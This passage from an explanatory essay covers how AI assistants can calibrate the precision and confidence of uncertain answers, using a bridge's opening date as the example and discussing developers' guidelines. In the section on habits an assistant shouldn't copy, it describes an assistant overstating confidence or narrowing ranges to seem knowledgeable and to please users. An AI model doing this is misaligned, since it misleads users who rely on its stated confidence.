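The starting range also matters. Someone who can see that the bridge is steel may already know that it is at most 225 years old, so he learns much less from "1901 to 1950". With 225 in place of 1,000 in the formula, the twenty-year answer scores higher until the penalty for an error reaches about 1.16. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their utility function ignores differences like this, because it treats every date in the starting range as equally likely and gives every error the same penalty. Their tests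 also can't evaluate answers of the form "either A or B", so they couldn't score "the 1920s or 1930s" as worded.

#### The same belief for a quiz, an essay and a plaque

In a pub quiz that accepts only the exact year and doesn't penalise mistakes, the user should write "1931". It will probably be wrong, but safer answers score nothing. If a wrong answer loses more than about 0.07 points, he should leave the question blank. In a multiple-choice quiz, how sure the assistant should sound depends on the other options. "1931" has a 99% chance of being right if the alternatives are 1911 and 1951, but only a 36% chance if they are 1928 and 1934.

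For an essay on the town's history, "between the wars" would usually be precise enough, and it is about 90% likely to be correct. But suppose the essay argues that the town built the bridge to create jobs during the Depression. That can't be true if the bridge opened before 1930. The assistant estimates a 40% chance that it did, so "between the wars" is too coarse to support the argument.

A plaque needs the exact year, and a mistake cast in bronze is expensive to fix. Any answer the assistant gave from memory would be either too vague or too likely to be wrong, so it should say that it doesn't know the year. "The 1920s or 1930s" would still help whoever has to search the archives.

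#### When to look it up

An assistant that can search the web or a library catalogue has a better option than any of these. With a penalty of 0.69 for a wrong answer, its best answer from memory scores 0.43, while a search that finds the right year 98% of the time would score 0.97. Searching is therefore worthwhile unless the delay and expense outweigh about half the value of an exact answer, which is unlikely when a search takes a few seconds.

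A bell curve leaves out some kinds of mistake, which further strengthens the case for searching. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has confused this bridge with one from another century. That lowers the chance of being correct by the same proportion for all four answers, so the choice between the twenty-year and fifty-year answers still depends on whether the penalty for an error is more than 0.69. But the chance that "1901 to 1950" is wrong rises from less than 0.1% to about 5%. Widening the range by a few decades wouldn't help much, whereas a search might reveal the confusion.

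Some questions don't need a search. If the user only wants to know whether the bridge could appear in a photograph from 1960, the assistant can say yes, unless it has reason to think it has the wrong bridge. For the plaque, one search may not be enough, because sources sometimes give the year construction ended instead of the year the bridge opened.

### Habits an assistant shouldn't copy

People often answer hard questions with less confidence than they normally require, because a safer answer would sound too vague. Ackerman and Goldsmith suggest that a speaker might also lower this standard to impress a new acquaintance. This can help the speaker, but the listener gets an answer that the speaker herself considers too doubtful.

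In the quiz, the assistant can answer "1931" even though it is only 7% likely to be right, because the user has little to lose from a wrong answer and would choose to take the risk if he knew the odds. His situation justifies the low standard, but when the assistant lowers the standard to seem knowledgeable, the user takes a risk he didn't choose and may not know about.

Bad guesses also do more damage when they come from an assistant. A person who guesses the wrong year for a bridge misleads one friend, who may hear a different year from someone else. An assistant can give the same wrong year to everyone who asks, and if two of them compare answers, their agreement will look like confirmation.

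People, even experts, also often say they are 90% certain of ranges that contain the truth only half the time. This may do little harm in casual conversation, because few listeners take such a figure literally, but users of an assistant sometimes will.

Suppose the assistant says it is 95% sure that the bridge opened between 1928 and 1934, when it actually believes the chance is 44%. A historian looking for a report of the opening ceremony reads the local newspaper for those seven years and finds nothing. Because he was told 95%, he concludes that the newspaper didn't cover the ceremony and stops looking. If the assistant had said "a bit less than even odds", it would still have made sense to start with those seven years, but he would have known to search other years when he found nothing.

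### Should an assistant give users what they choose?

One could object that this puts the designer's idea of a good answer above the user's. Most people in the ranking studies preferred a narrow range that missed the truth to a broad one that contained it. Yaniv and Foster argue that the social norms of conversation "may diverge from and even supersede the demands of calibration accuracy". If people want narrow answers that sometimes miss, an assistant that insists on wide ones could seem pedantic or even paternalistic.

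In Yaniv and Foster's model of what listeners like, using their estimate of how much listeners mind wide ranges, the best answer about the bridge is a range of six or seven years, such as "1928 to 1934". With the scores in the table, the best range was more than three times as wide. "1928 to 1934" would do worse than "I don't know" whenever the penalty for an error was more than about 0.57. The main reason for the difference is that a near miss gets nearly full credit in the listener model and none in the utility function.

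Near misses are useful for many purposes. If the bridge opened in 1935, a tourist who heard "1928 to 1934" is hardly worse off. This is a reason for the assistant to give a good best guess, and its best guess is 1931 however wide a range it gives. As an earlier section explained, the people in the ranking studies may have chosen the estimate closer to the truth. If so, an assistant can satisfy them by stating its best guess, and it gains nothing by narrowing the range.

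Those people also knew the right answer. An assistant's user usually doesn't, so when he gives a thumbs-up to "1928 to 1934" he is reacting to how the answer looks. His approval is weak evidence of whether he would accept narrower ranges that are wrong more than half the time.

If assistants copied this preference, it could also become less reasonable. One good reason to prefer a narrow range is that it suggests the speaker knows more. But an assistant that narrowed all its ranges to please people would sound well informed whether or not it was, so users could no longer learn anything from the width.

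The objection is stronger when users see the results. Someone who asks every morning when the bus will come finds out within minutes whether the answer was right. If after a month he still prefers "8:10 to 8:12" to "8:05 to 8:20", the assistant should probably give him the narrow range, because he has experienced the misses and accepted them.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tries to address the same tension in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In a passage from the October 2026 version, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI criticises models for seeking immediate approval. It also warns that a model undermines a person's agency if it privately decides what that person "really" wants. It proposes that the model consider how the user might respond to relevant information, and leave the decision to the user. For the bridge,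 the relevant information is how often ranges like "1928 to 1934" are right.

### Giving a guess, a range and a confidence together

Much of the conflict disappears if the assistant doesn't have to put everything it knows into a single date or range. It could say:

> Probably around 1931. There's about a 90% chance it opened between 1921 and 1941.

The quiz player can write down 1931. The essay writer can see that "between the wars" is fairly safe and that the bridge may predate the Depression. The person ordering the plaque can see that he needs to check the date. The assistant doesn't have to know which of them is asking, and none of them has to treat its best guess as an established fact.

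Gaertig and Simmons's experiments on advice suggest that people accept answers like this. Ellinger and Groh propose a related combination as a next step for language models, in which the grain of an answer reflects the model's knowledge and a phrase such as "probably" expresses its confidence in the answer at that grain.

Adding a range makes an answer longer. The example has fourteen words, ten more than "It opened in 1931." In a history of a city with thirty uncertain dates, the longer form would add 300 words and sixty years for the reader to keep track of. The reader might stop reading the ranges, including the one that matters to them. There don't seem to be any experiments on how much attention people give to answers in this form, or on how soon they start to skip the ranges.

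An assistant can keep its answers short by giving the estimate, range and probability together only where the uncertainty could change what the user does. In a long text, it can say once at the top that every range has about a 90% chance of containing the true date, and then write "1931 (1921–1941)". Where the user has no use for the range, "around 1931" is enough.

A reader in a hurry may also copy the first number and ignore the rest. That is fine for a quiz, but when the assistant knows that an error would be expensive, as on a plaque, it should begin with the warning: "I'm not sure of the exact year, so I'd check the county records before ordering the plaque. My best guess is 1931."

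None of this helps if the stated confidence is wrong, as it was in the tests of language models' intervals. A developer would first have to test the assistant's ranges on questions with known answers and widen them as needed, because otherwise the extra sentence would make a bad range seem more reliable than it is.

### What developers' guidelines ask for

The basic rule in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec was to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does (OpenAI, 2025). The model should be more explicit when it is more uncertain or when a wrong answer could cause more harm. This advice fits the finding that people adapt their answers to the asker's purpose, and an assistant following it would treat the quiz and the plaque differently.

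In that version, models were supposed to give uncertain numbers as round figures with words such as "about", or as a range where appropriate. In one example, a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age. "Over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable answers, and "127" is not. Here, the width of the answer is meant to reflect the likely error.

In another example, a user asks for the MD5 hash of a word, a string of 32 characters that a computer calculates from the text. If the model doesn't remember the hash, it should say so and recommend a tool. A nearly correct hash is useless, so the model can't give a coarser answer instead. The plaque is a similar case.

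The guideline was less helpful on how to choose between a coarse answer and a precise one. It ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking did not account for grain size, so "the 1920s or 1930s" and "some time in the last thousand years" would both count as confident right answers.

A ranking also doesn't establish how sure a model needs to be before it answers. "The 1930s" has a 52% chance of ranking above "no answer" and a 48% chance of ranking below it. Whether the model should give that answer depends on how much better a right answer is than none, and how much worse a wrong one is. The value *c* in the bridge example is a rough measure of this trade-off.

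By default, the 2025 version also told models to express uncertainty with phrases like "I think" or "I'm not sure", and not with percentages or confidence intervals unless someone asked for them. That would rule out the second sentence of the combined answer about the bridge. It also fits poorly with the finding that people rate human advisers lower for saying "probably" or "not sure", but not for giving a percentage. The rule has some merit, since a percentage from a badly calibrated model can make users overconfident, but it looks too strict for a model with well-tested ranges.

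OpenAI's examples didn't always follow the advice on round numbers. In one, a user asks for the population of Paraguay, and the recommended answer, taken from a web search, is "approximately 6,972,807". "About 7 million" would suit most purposes and better reflect the uncertainty of an estimate. Searching was still right, because the answer OpenAI marked as a mistake relied on an out-of-date census figure.

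OpenAI has since revised the document, so these rules may not be its current policy. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that removed outdated guidance for older models and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. The new version also explains how the model should use earlier conversations and other context to understand what a user wants, which could help it choose a suitable grain size. However, it drops much of the detailed guidance on style.

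Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He criticises many of its new examples for having obvious answers and so giving little help with difficult cases. The extinct species example in the 2025 version has the same weakness, since hardly anyone would defend an unsure model answering "127". Choosing between "the 1930s" and "the 1920s or 1930s" is much harder.

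He also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's corresponding document, the Claude Constitution, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. A rule such as "use round numbers" is easy to check but won't suit every purpose. A general commitment to honesty covers more situations, but two honest assistants could still disagree about whether to say "the 1930s" when they are 52% sure.

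A model may not be able to apply a good rule just because it is written down. Ellinger and Groh instructed four untrained models to give the finest answer they could rely on, a coarser one if unsure of the details, and no answer if nothing was reliable. On a scale where a perfect answer scores 100, this changed three models' scores on dates by less than four points, while the largest model, Gemma, gained ten. On places, Gemma's score rose from 19 to 33, its best result with any method, while the score of the much smaller Ministral fell from −12 to −25. Larger models may be better at following such a rule, although four models are too few to be sure. Developers can also train a model on a guideline instead of only including it in the instructions.
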